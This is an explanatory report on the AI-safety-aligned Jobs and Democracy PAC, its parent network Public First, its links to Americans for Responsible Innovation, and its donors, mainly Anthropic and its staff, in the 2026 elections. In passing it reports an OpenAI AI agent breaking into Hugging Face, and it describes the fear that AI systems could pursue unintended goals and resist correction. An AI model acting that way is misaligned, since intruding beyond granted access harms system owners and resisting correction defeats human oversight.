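# Jobs and Democracy PAC, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Safety Movement

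## What Jobs and Democracy PAC is and what it has done

Jobs and Democracy PAC is an American political committee that spends money to elect Democrats who want legal safeguards on artificial intelligence. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads it. It belongs to Public First, a network of one nonprofit and three committees that Carson set up in November 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. By December 1, 2026, the PAC had reported about $18.5 million in election spending. Roughly four-fifths of that went to help one candidate, Alex Bores of New York, who lost. Carson also leads an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Critics say the PAC channels money from "doomers", their word for people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe.

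### Super PACs and 501(c)(4)s

The network combines two kinds of organization, and the rules for each matter to almost every dispute about it.

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it names its donors and doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, calls it an "independent expenditure-only political committee". An independent expenditure is money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with the campaign. A super PAC must report larger purchases within 48 hours, or within 24 as election day nears, and its treasurer signs these reports under penalty of perjury. The treasurer of Jobs and Democracy PAC certified in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, that the PAC's ads for Bores were "not made in cooperation,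 consultation, or concert with" any candidate.

A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a "social welfare" nonprofit. It may lobby, and it may do some election work as long as that is not its main purpose. It must report its election spending to the FEC but not its donors. ProPublica's *Jobs With Justice* page describes this disclosure rule for an unrelated group of the same type.

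A donor can therefore fund the super PAC without being named. The donor gives to the nonprofit, the nonprofit gives to the super PAC, and the super PAC truthfully lists the nonprofit as its donor. Campaign finance reporters call this dark money. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, applies the term to this network in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, although it classes the network as "pro-safety" in its own data.

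### The network and its rival

The nonprofit at the top is Public First Action. *Public First*, a profile by Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics, lists the three super PACs below it. Jobs and Democracy PAC works on Democratic races; Defending Our Values PAC, which Stewart leads, works on Republican ones; and the third, called Public First, covers both parties. In practice, the third has collected money and passed it on. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows no election spending by it and one transfer of $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC on June 12, 2026, eleven days before the New York primary.

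Public First Action sometimes works outside these three committees. In May 2026 it gave $500,000 to an outside super PAC, Abundant Future, that was opposing a Democratic candidate in San Francisco, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online log of campaign filings. Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending is therefore only part of what the network does in Democratic politics.

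The network is structured like the group it was built to fight, Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors lighter regulation of AI and launched in August 2025. Leading the Future also has a Democratic arm (Think Big), a Republican arm (American Mission) and a 501(c)(4) (Build American AI). The news outlet NOTUS reported that it raised $50.3 million in 2025. Nearly all of that came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Brockman's wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million.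 That total includes a large gift from the AI company Anthropic.

Carson and Stewart presented their network as a counterweight. They worried that a legislator who wrote an AI bill would face millions of dollars in attack ads and have nobody to answer them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described the contest in much the same way to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. In his account, both sides are mainly addressing politicians. Leading the Future wants them to know that regulating without the industry's input has consequences, and Public First wants them to know that help will come if they try to regulate. But Kovacevich disagrees with the network about who started the contest, because he sees Leading the Future as a reaction to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

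Public First Action wants the companies that build the most capable AI systems to disclose more about them, and it supports export controls on advanced AI chips. It also opposes federal preemption, in which a national law would override state AI laws. Leading the Future says it wants guardrails too, but in a single national framework. The two networks disagree most clearly about preemption, because states have passed AI safety laws while Congress has not.

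### Why the AI safety movement cares about elections

In the launch statement quoted in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, Carson promised to guard against "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". Any politician could name the first three, but the concern about humanity comes from the AI safety movement, the researchers, advocates and donors who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They worry, for example, that someone could use an AI system to help make a biological weapon, or that a very capable system could pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction.

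Much of the AI safety movement's early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and donors who wanted evidence that their gifts worked. Its followers try to calculate where a dollar or an hour of work does the most good. At first that mostly meant fighting global poverty, with malaria nets as the standard example. Over the following decade, many of them came to think that preventing a global catastrophe could matter even more, since a disaster that ended humanity would also prevent all later generations from existing. They put AI near the top of their list of possible causes. The largest funder in effective altruism is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which draws chiefly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The two movements only partly overlap,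 since many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and many people who fear advanced AI have never had any connection to effective altruism.

Such donors have reason to care about law, rather than just paying for research, because a safety method helps only if companies use it. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may fall behind a competitor that skips the tests, so even a well-meaning company has a reason to test less. A law holds them all to the same requirements. Disclosure rules also let outsiders check what a company says about its own precautions. Someone who accepts this reasoning and thinks the stakes are enormous will consider a few million dollars a small price for supporting a friendly legislator.

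### Where the PAC spent its money

The table gives the PAC's independent expenditures as Transformer compiled them on December 1, 2026 from the filings of FEC committee C00928374.

| Candidate | Seat | Contest | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York 12th | Primary | $15.03 million for |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4th | Primary | $1.62 million for |
| Gabe Evans (R) | Colorado 8th | General election | $599,445 against |
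| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th | Primary | $570,204 for |
| Colin Allred (D) | Texas 33rd | Primary and runoff | $399,676 for |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | Primary | $263,250 for |

The PAC's first large effort was in North Carolina, where Foushee, the incumbent, faced a primary in early March. The PAC reported all of its spending there over five days, February 19 to 23, including one purchase of about $1 million. At that point it had spent less than $300,000 supporting Bores. Foushee won. Allred also won, by 55 percent to 45 in a May runoff, and Brooks, a firefighter, won with 42 percent in a field of four.

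The PAC reported about $1 million of spending against Jesse Jackson Jr., whom Think Big was supporting in Illinois's 2nd district, but amended every item to zero in early March.

The race in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, was on a much larger scale. Bores, a state assemblyman, was running for the seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. He campaigned on his sponsorship of the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its main target. Think Big reported its first spending against him on December 10, 2025, more than two months before Jobs and Democracy PAC reported any spending in his support.

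Think Big far outspent the PAC for most of the race. By late March, Think Big had spent $2.4 million and Jobs and Democracy PAC perhaps half a million. In its June 10 filing, the PAC reported having spent $3.94 million on Bores so far. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* recorded $5.7 million by June 13, $8.3 million by June 19, when the PAC passed Think Big, and $10.8 million by the day before the vote. Whichever final total one accepts, the PAC spent more than two-thirds of its Bores money in the last two weeks.

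The final totals for Bores differ. Transformer's figure is $15.03 million, while Citation Needed has $13.2 million and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* has roughly $13 million. Part of the difference may come from errors in the PAC's filings. The FEC queried its report for April 1 to June 3, and the treasurer replied in Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), dated August 5. He or she promised new procedures after questions about late reports, and said that the FEC's filing software had left a donated production cost for Brooks off one schedule and kept a fully refunded digital ad purchase on it. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says that its system automatically replaces old filings with amended ones, but any error that an amendment doesn't fix will remain in the tracker. These errors are a reason to expect small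 mismatches, but they do not by themselves account for a gap of $1.8 million, so the total for Bores is best given as "$13 million to $15 million".

Rogelberg's larger figure of $19 million covers every pro-safety group that backed Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC is separate from Dream NYC, You Can Push Back and Tomorrow Together. Dream NYC also reported to the FEC that it spent money supporting Bores, and You Can Push Back has its own committee number in its 2026 filings. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) describes Tomorrow Together, which is a Democratic group.

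On June 23 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, by about 39 percent to 35. The effect of AI money on the race is harder to judge than the result suggests. Lasher had endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and a super PAC with backing from Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* points out that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. The winner therefore agrees with Bores on much of AI policy, and he told both camps on election night not to expect any influence.

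Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a pro-regulation advocacy group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash nearly carried him to Congress. Calvin may be right, but little-known candidates often start in single digits, and his account leaves out the $13 million or more that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent supporting Bores. In Kovacevich's view, the network wanted to be able to say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and it cannot. Nobody has a good way to separate the effect of the attack ads from that of the supporting ads, and AI may not have decided many votes in either direction. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other.

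### The November election

Both AI networks spent much less in the autumn than in the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Democrats then won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits anger over AI data centers. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the crypto and AI super PACs' money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

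Jobs and Democracy PAC can claim very little of this. Its totals for Allred, Brooks and Poindexter were the same on December 1 as in May, so it spent nothing more on them after the spring. Its only general election spending was the $599,445 against Gabe Evans, a first-term Republican from Colorado. Colorado Politics (2025) counted his district among a handful of evenly divided seats, so money might at least have mattered there. The PAC had $670,390 left on September 30, so it could hardly have done more without new money.

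## How the PAC is connected to Americans for Responsible Innovation

The strongest link between Jobs and Democracy PAC and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is Brad Carson, who leads both. The two organizations also want many of the same laws. ARI's tax data and the filing from ARI's own PAC show no money passing between ARI and the Public First network. But the tax data end in 2024, almost a year before Carson and Stewart launched Public First, so they could not show a gift to it.

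### Carson's two jobs

Carson came to AI policy after several other careers. He represented eastern Oklahoma in the House from 2001 to 2005 as a moderate Democrat, then lost a race for the Senate. He managed the Cherokee Nation's businesses, served in Iraq as a Navy intelligence officer, and held senior Pentagon posts under President Obama, including Under Secretary of the Army. In 2021 he became president of the University of Tulsa, and he co-founded ARI while in that job. He left the university in May 2025 to lead ARI full time, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). Six months later he and Stewart launched Public First, hoping to raise $50 million.

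Carson kept the ARI post when he took on the new one. In March 2026, about two weeks after the PAC's first win in North Carolina, he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee as ARI's president. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he discussed Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, and asked whether Congress would repeat its mistakes with AI. On July 30, five weeks after Bores lost in New York, he co-led a letter to President Trump, again as ARI's president, requesting an investigation of OpenAI after one of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models (listed in ARI's *In the News*).

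Carson therefore ran ARI throughout the PAC's primary campaign. The July letter is the latest firm date for his ARI title, so he probably still held both posts in December. ARI's biography of him, *Brad Carson*, can't be used to date his tenure because it still describes him as running the University of Tulsa.

Carson is also the only person known to hold a senior position on both sides. Impala, a database of nonprofits, does not list Stewart on ARI's board. It lists three members: Carson, his co-founder Eric Gastfriend, and Thomas Adelson.

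### What ARI is

Carson and Gastfriend, who had founded a health technology startup, set up ARI in late 2023. They introduced it to the public on March 6, 2024, in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), which is probably why some accounts give 2024 as the founding year. ARI is a 501(c)(4), like Public First Action. Its affiliate, the Center for Responsible Innovation, does policy research and education.

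*Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out ten principles. Some would suit an industry group: maintaining America's lead, embracing transformation and moving quickly. Others concern the government's competence, such as training officials, building "regulatory muscle", coping with uncertainty and using AI responsibly in public agencies. The remaining three are about companies. ARI wants to match rules to the level of risk, counteract the concentration of power and avoid regulatory capture. Capture occurs when an industry gains control over its regulators, for instance by helping to write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

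Carson told Roll Call that he wants to prevent both "near-term harms", such as damage to children, and a loss of control over "misaligned" AI, meaning systems with unintended goals. He thinks the two are connected because if AI weakens people's ability to think clearly and degrades democratic institutions, those institutions will be less able to deal with a dangerous system later. On that view, someone who mainly fears an AI catastrophe still has reason to work on child safety or jobs.

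### How far their policies match

ARI and Public First Action agree most closely in opposing federal preemption of state AI laws. As ARI's president, Carson has campaigned against Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to sue states with certain AI laws or withhold money from them. He has also attacked the White House's proposed national framework, arguing in an op-ed that it would stop state legislators from acting while leaving children and creative workers exposed (summarized by Rocco in *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids*).

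In June 2026, ARI and another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, organized a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers. It urged Congress to reject the preemption provision in a draft House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The Hill reported on the letter on June 16, a week before the New York primary, while the PAC was spending millions to elect the sponsor of a state AI law. In September, ARI began a campaign for AI legislation in all 50 states.

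The PAC and ARI also agree on chip exports. ARI supports export controls on advanced AI chips, and Carson told Roll Call that he and Stewart would back candidates who believe "we shouldn't sell our best chips to China".

Public First Action and ARI align less closely on transparency. Public First Action wants a general requirement that the leading companies disclose more, while ARI's recent efforts include requests about particular cases, such as the letter on OpenAI, which asked that independent auditors take part in the investigation. ARI also works on subjects well outside the network's main demands. In July, it published a Morning Consult poll of more than 2,200 registered voters, 71 percent of whom favored stricter rules or limits on building data centers.

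Shared policy positions are weak evidence of an organizational tie, since many groups oppose preemption and favor chip controls. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, co-led two of ARI's letters. The overlap matters more here because the same man presents both groups' agendas, to members of Congress in one job and to candidates and donors in the other.

### Who pays for ARI

ARI voluntarily names some of its donors. The organizations are Coefficient Giving, Inclusive Abundance Action, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The individuals are Carson and his wife Julie, Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl, and Steve Newman. ARI does not give amounts or present the list as complete. It also advertises a recommendation from Founders Pledge, a charity with roots in effective altruism that advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

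The largest gift on record came from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. In 2024, its program on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" recommended $3 million over two years for ARI's general support, which ARI could spend as it chose. The same program recommended another $3 million over two years for ARI's affiliate, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*.

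Tax data in Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* include a payment of $2,948,728 to ARI from the grantmaker's own 501(c)(4). The sum is so close to $3 million that it is almost certainly the first grant, which was meant to cover two years, paid all at once. Kindora dates the payment to 2025, but this looks like a labeling error, because its revenue, spending and asset figures for the fund match the 2024 figures in ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, and Impala lists a grant of the same size in 2024. ProPublica also lists Tuna and Moskovitz as directors of the fund.

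ARI's revenue was $502,000 in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*. That one payment from Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy was therefore about 57 percent of ARI's income in its first full year. The percentage overstates ARI's usual dependence on the philanthropy, because the money was meant to last two years. The philanthropy funded ARI because it was concerned about severe risks from AI.

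The grant was not a gift to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which did not exist yet. Money for ARI may have helped the PAC indirectly by giving Carson a staff, a platform and a reputation in AI policy before he started raising money for elections, but no filing would record that kind of benefit.

### ARI PAC

ARI also has its own political action committee, ARI PAC (FEC committee C00893883), which is easy to confuse with Jobs and Democracy PAC because of the similar names. ARI PAC is a traditional PAC, which collects limited contributions from individuals and gives limited amounts directly to candidates. Jobs and Democracy PAC is a super PAC, so it may not give to candidates and buys its own advertising instead.

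| | ARI PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Parent organization | ARI | Public First Action |
| Most a person may give | $5,000 a year | No limit |
| Contributions from companies | Illegal | Legal |
| Gifts to candidates | Legal, within limits | Illegal |
| Parties supported | Both | Democrats |
| Money spent in 2026 | $109,277 by June 3 | About $18.5 million by December 1 |

Gastfriend signs ARI PAC's filings as treasurer. The one he submitted before the New York primary, ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), covers May 14 to June 3. It lists $5,000 donations from each of four people, an Anthropic employee, an employee of METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), a research scientist at Adobe and a self-employed trader. These sums are tiny compared with the super PAC's budget.

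In the same three weeks, ARI PAC gave $20,000 to twelve committees, none of which belonged to a candidate Jobs and Democracy PAC had backed. Gastfriend filed the report for the New York primary, but it lists no gift to Bores. The two New York recipients were Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Pat Ryan, a Democrat, who both represent districts north of New York City. Other recipients included Republican Senators Pete Ricketts and Jon Husted and Democrats Frank Pallone and Josh Gottheimer.

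The lack of overlap has limited significance, partly because about half the recipients were Republicans, whom a super PAC for Democrats would not support. The report also itemizes less than a fifth of the $107,000 that ARI PAC had given since January. Foushee and Allred both faced primaries before May 14, and the report would not show a gift made to either before that date.

The spending pattern suggests that the two committees have different purposes. ARI PAC gives $1,000 or $2,500 to many sitting members of Congress in both parties, as an ordinary lobbying group does to stay on good terms with them. Jobs and Democracy PAC used most of its money to support one newcomer.

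### Transfers, staff and vendors

ARI PAC reported no income from other political committees and no independent expenditures between January 1 and June 3, 2026. None of the contributions it itemized went to a Public First committee. Its only vendor in the three-week reporting period was Stripe, the payment processor, which charged $166.30. The report lists its address as an office suite on 17th Street NW in Washington, which alone doesn't show a connection with anyone.

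ARI's own staff appear to run ARI PAC. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *PAC Assistant*, a job advertisement, lists duties that include processing contributions, helping with FEC reports and arranging fundraisers with candidates. ARI PAC had reported only $2,277 in operating costs for the year by June 3, far too little to pay an employee, so ARI presumably covers the salary. All the advertised work is for ARI's own PAC, and none is for Public First.

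That kind of contact with candidates is routine for a traditional PAC. But if Carson meets a candidate on ARI's behalf, he can't discuss the super PAC's advertising plans because of the ban on coordination.

No transfer from ARI to Public First Action has appeared, but these records do not rule one out. ARI could legally give money to Public First Action because both are 501(c)(4)s. A nonprofit must list its larger grants to other American organizations on its tax return, so such a gift would normally become public. However, ARI's return for 2025 would cover only the first weeks of Public First's existence, and its return for 2026, the election year, is not due until May 2027.

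### Different rules on corporate money

Carson's two organizations differ most clearly in whose money they accept. ARI does not take money from for-profit corporations or foreign entities. It says this is "to maintain our independence" as a group acting in the public interest, and that its donors have no role in running it. Public First Action accepts corporate money, and its best-known donor is Anthropic, which would have to follow the disclosure rules that the network wants.

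ARI's statement explains its own rule but not why its president's other organization has a different one. The most likely reason is the amount of money Carson and Stewart wanted to raise. Their initial goal of $50 million was almost ten times ARI's revenue for 2024, and they were trying to match a rival funded by some of the richest people in technology. Few donors can give that much, and many of those who care about AI made their money from it. This is an inference from the figures, not Carson's own account.

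ARI's rule applies only to companies, not their employees, so the Anthropic employee's $5,000 gift to ARI PAC did not break it. The rule also doesn't cover what ARI's leaders do at other organizations. An AI company that likes Carson's policies cannot donate to ARI, but it can donate to Public First Action, where he will use the money to elect people who agree with him.

Carson could reasonably reply that the organizations are separate so that ARI can truthfully promise that no company pays for its research or lobbying. But ARI's principles include avoiding regulatory capture, and its president relies on an AI company's money in his other job. Both facts are relevant to judging ARI's independence when it takes a position that affects Anthropic, such as what the largest developers should have to disclose.

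## Where the money comes from

About four-fifths of the money donors had given Jobs and Democracy PAC by September 30, 2026 came from people whose names are not public. They gave it to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the top of the network, which passed it on. Most of the rest came from individual employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, more than any other known donor, on the condition that none of it go toward elections.

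### Three routes to the PAC

Money can reach the PAC through Public First Action, through the super PAC Public First, or directly. Transformer lists what the PAC had received by each route as of September 30.

| Source | Amount | Can the public see who gave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | $15.40 million | No |
| Public First (super PAC) | $4.05 million | Mostly |
| Direct donors | $250,500 | Yes |

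These sums come to $19.7 million, while Transformer puts the PAC's total receipts at $20.74 million. Most of the difference is probably a refund. On March 31 the PAC recorded $979,408 from Bryson Gillette, the firm that makes and places its ads. A few weeks earlier, the PAC had amended its reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr. from about $1 million to zero.

Jobs and Democracy PAC reports the date and amount of each transfer it receives from Public First Action, and how it spends the money. In April, for example, it reported paying Bryson Gillette $18,000 to produce advertising for Brian Poindexter in Ohio and $57,720 to run it online. The public can therefore trace money from the nonprofit to the ad, but not from the donor to the nonprofit.

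People who see the ads may not learn that AI is the reason for them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an ad from Jobs and Democracy PAC supporting Colin Allred in Texas and one from its Republican sister committee supporting Carlos De La Cruz. Each ad matched its party's view of President Trump, and neither mentioned AI.

Money that passes through the Public First super PAC is easier to trace, because a super PAC must report each larger donor's name, employer and occupation. Public First's filing for the second quarter of 2026 lists four payments to Jobs and Democracy PAC, totaling $3.3 million: $750,000 on May 22, $150,000 on May 26, $400,000 on June 3 and $2 million on June 12.

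The dates show where most of this money came from. Public First began the quarter with $445,842. The only large donation it received before June 8 was $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on May 4. By June 3 it had sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so at least $850,000 of that must have come from Amodei. That left Public First with less than $150,000. From June 8 to 11, four other Anthropic employees and one Google DeepMind employee gave it $2.4 million. On June 12 it sent the PAC another $2 million, so at least $1.85 million of that must have come from those five people.

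New York voters did not have these names when they voted on June 23, because Public First did not file its report until July 15. Jobs and Democracy PAC filed a report before the primary, but it covered only the period up to June 3 and would have listed Public First, not Amodei, as the source of the May money. If Amodei had given directly to the PAC, his name would have appeared before the vote. There is no evidence that anyone routed the money through Public First to prevent that. The June gifts would not have been disclosed until July, whichever super PAC had received them.

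### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on February 12. It cited the dangers of people misusing AI systems and of the systems acting against their users' intentions, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political groups. The announcement did not mention any limit on using the money in elections. By April, Transformer was reporting that the money could not be used to "influence federal elections". When Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million on July 21, it described a broader rule, under which neither gift may be used to help or hurt a candidate at any level of government.

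A recipient accepts a restriction like this as a condition of the gift. Public First Action may spend Anthropic's gifts on polling, lobbying, staff or ads about AI policy, but not on ads for a candidate or on transfers to its super PACs. It has plenty of permitted work to pay for. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published four days before the second gift, reported on a campaign to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans. The nonprofit doesn't publish accounts that would show whether it keeps the money separate, so outsiders can't check, though Anthropic could presumably ask.

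The restricted gifts might free other money for elections, depending on how much the recipient had already planned to spend on education. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from various donors and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can use the gift to pay for its education program and move its own $20 million to elections, tripling its election budget without breaking the restriction. But if it had never planned to spend much on education, the gift would pay for a new program and leave the election budget unchanged.

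Nobody outside Public First Action knows which case is closer to the truth, but the timing fits the first case. Citation Needed's list of dated transfers shows the nonprofit sending only $50,000 to its super PACs before Anthropic's February announcement. The larger transfers began five days after the announcement and reached $5.5 million within another week. However, North Carolina and Texas held primaries in early March, so a group that planned to spend money there would have had to move it in February anyway.

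Anthropic's gifts can also help because of how tax law limits election spending. Many lawyers think a 501(c)(4) can spend just under half of its total spending on election work. On that reading, every dollar Public First Action spends on education lets it spend nearly a dollar on elections. It may not have needed that extra allowance, since its known transfers to super PACs total less than half of what it says it raised from donors other than Anthropic.

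The restriction probably keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of the PAC's ads, but giving a group $40 million for other work probably still affects how much it can spend on elections. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center, goes further. It lists Anthropic among the AI companies and investors that have given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups "in an open effort to elect candidates". That describes Anthropic's gifts accurately only if the restriction makes no practical difference.

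Anthropic has well-documented ties to the AI safety movement. Its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and its early investors included two of the movement's most important donors, Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. But Anthropic is also a very large business with a stake in how governments regulate AI, so its gifts are weaker evidence of funding from the movement than a safety charity's grant would be.

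### Donors who gave under their own names

The table lists every donor who had given at least $50,000 to Public First or Jobs and Democracy PAC by September 30. Transformer compiled the data from FEC filings.

| Donor | Employer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $999,900 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
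| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $50,000 |

Leike gave $400,000 to Public First and $100,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Sastry and Markov gave only to Jobs and Democracy PAC, and the others gave only to Public First.

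Super PACs must report their donors' employers, so "Anthropic" appears beside gifts the company did not make. The company isn't among the donors to the Public First super PAC, although Citation Needed describes the PAC as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". Six Anthropic employees gave it $3.15 million, or 64 percent of its income. Their gifts, unlike the company's own gifts elsewhere, came with no ban on using the money in elections. They made up between 13 and 17 percent of the donations that reached Jobs and Democracy PAC, depending on which dollars one assumes Public First passed on.

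OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for the campaign against Alex Bores in New York, but *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the company's top-donating employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. Pho and Waldron found no such split between employees and their employer at Anthropic.

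Amodei's donation is harder to separate from Anthropic than the engineers' donations are, because he runs the company. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) points out that Public First may use his donation for or against candidates. His own money could therefore fund election work that his company's gift excluded. That is legal, and he may well have wanted to keep his politics apart from the company's, but his $1 million is still some evidence of where Anthropic stands.

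These donors' ties to the AI safety movement vary, and so does the evidence for them. Leike's job is central to the movement, since he leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Cohen is an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley. Transformer described the donors who had come forward by April as linked to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community, but gave no details for most of them. For Kravec, Joseph and Woolverton, the filings list only an employer and a title such as "Member of Technical Staff". Someone who gives $250,000 to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards presumably cares about AI safety, but isn't necessarily an effective altruist.

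Transformer reported only one large donor's reasons for giving. Cohen said he was "really concerned about the AI industry's political spending in Washington" and wanted to counteract as much of it as he could. Many people with no interest in AI catastrophes would give the same reason.

### The money without a name

On June 30, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. If so, more than $60 million came from other donors. Named donors have given the three super PACs about $4.4 million. Even if the $80 million includes those gifts, more than $55 million remains, about 70 percent of the total, and no donor has publicly accounted for it.

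The $80 million figure comes from the group itself, which has a reason to announce a large number because it wants to reassure nervous legislators. The figure is at least consistent with Brad Carson's statement to Axios in April that Public First Action had more than $50 million on hand. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so other donors must have provided at least $30 million. The nonprofit's 2026 tax return will show its income but not the names of its donors.

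The $20 million that Public First Action raised in ten days at the end of June equals the second gift that Anthropic announced three weeks later. If Anthropic had already promised that gift and the group counted the promise, both the group's total and the statement to Axios could be accurate, and the unexplained sum would be nearer to $35 million. There's no direct evidence for this, and the group attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. But the possibility is a reason to be careful with the larger figure.

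If the second gift came on top of the $80 million, the total since July is more than $100 million, and Anthropic's share is at most 40 percent. The June total almost certainly did not include all of Anthropic's $40 million. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) mentioned the $40 million alongside the $80 million in August, which could make readers think the company had supplied half of the $80 million.

Much less than this has gone to super PACs. Koltai found that by the start of November, Public First Action had sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First. If Public First Action has kept to Anthropic's terms, all $24.3 million came from undisclosed donors. Public First's reported fundraising hardly changed between June and September, so the share of the network's election money that came from named donors did not grow after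 the New York primary. The super PACs' post-election reports, due on December 3, cover the final weeks of the campaign up to November 23. They could raise the totals, but they would still list the nonprofit rather than its donors.

The evidence that the hidden donors belong to the AI safety movement is mostly circumstantial. The donors who gave openly come largely from AI companies and AI research, and the hidden ones may resemble them, though donors who choose secrecy may also differ from those who don't. When the network launched, anonymous sources told The New York Times about "allied donors who are loosely tied to the effective altruism movement", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*. This is some evidence, but the sources were describing plans before most of the money had come in, and "loosely tied" could describe many wealthy people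 in San Francisco. A good part of the $55 million probably comes from people worried about severe risks from AI, but nobody can say what percentage.

### People the press has linked to the network

According to Gizmodo's summary, the Times' launch report connected three wealthy men with Public First: Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Moskovitz. Transformer lists none of them as donors to Public First or Jobs and Democracy PAC. They could have given to the nonprofit without the public knowing, but a report that someone "seems to be involved" is not evidence of a donation.

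Moskovitz is the most relevant of the three to the question of effective altruist money, because his fortune is a main source of Coefficient Giving's funds. A representative told Gizmodo that Moskovitz and his philanthropic organizations were not funding the effort. This is the only direct statement from his side, and no filing contradicts it. Coefficient Giving's support for ARI, Carson's other organization, doesn't contradict it either, because that money went to a separate group before the network existed.

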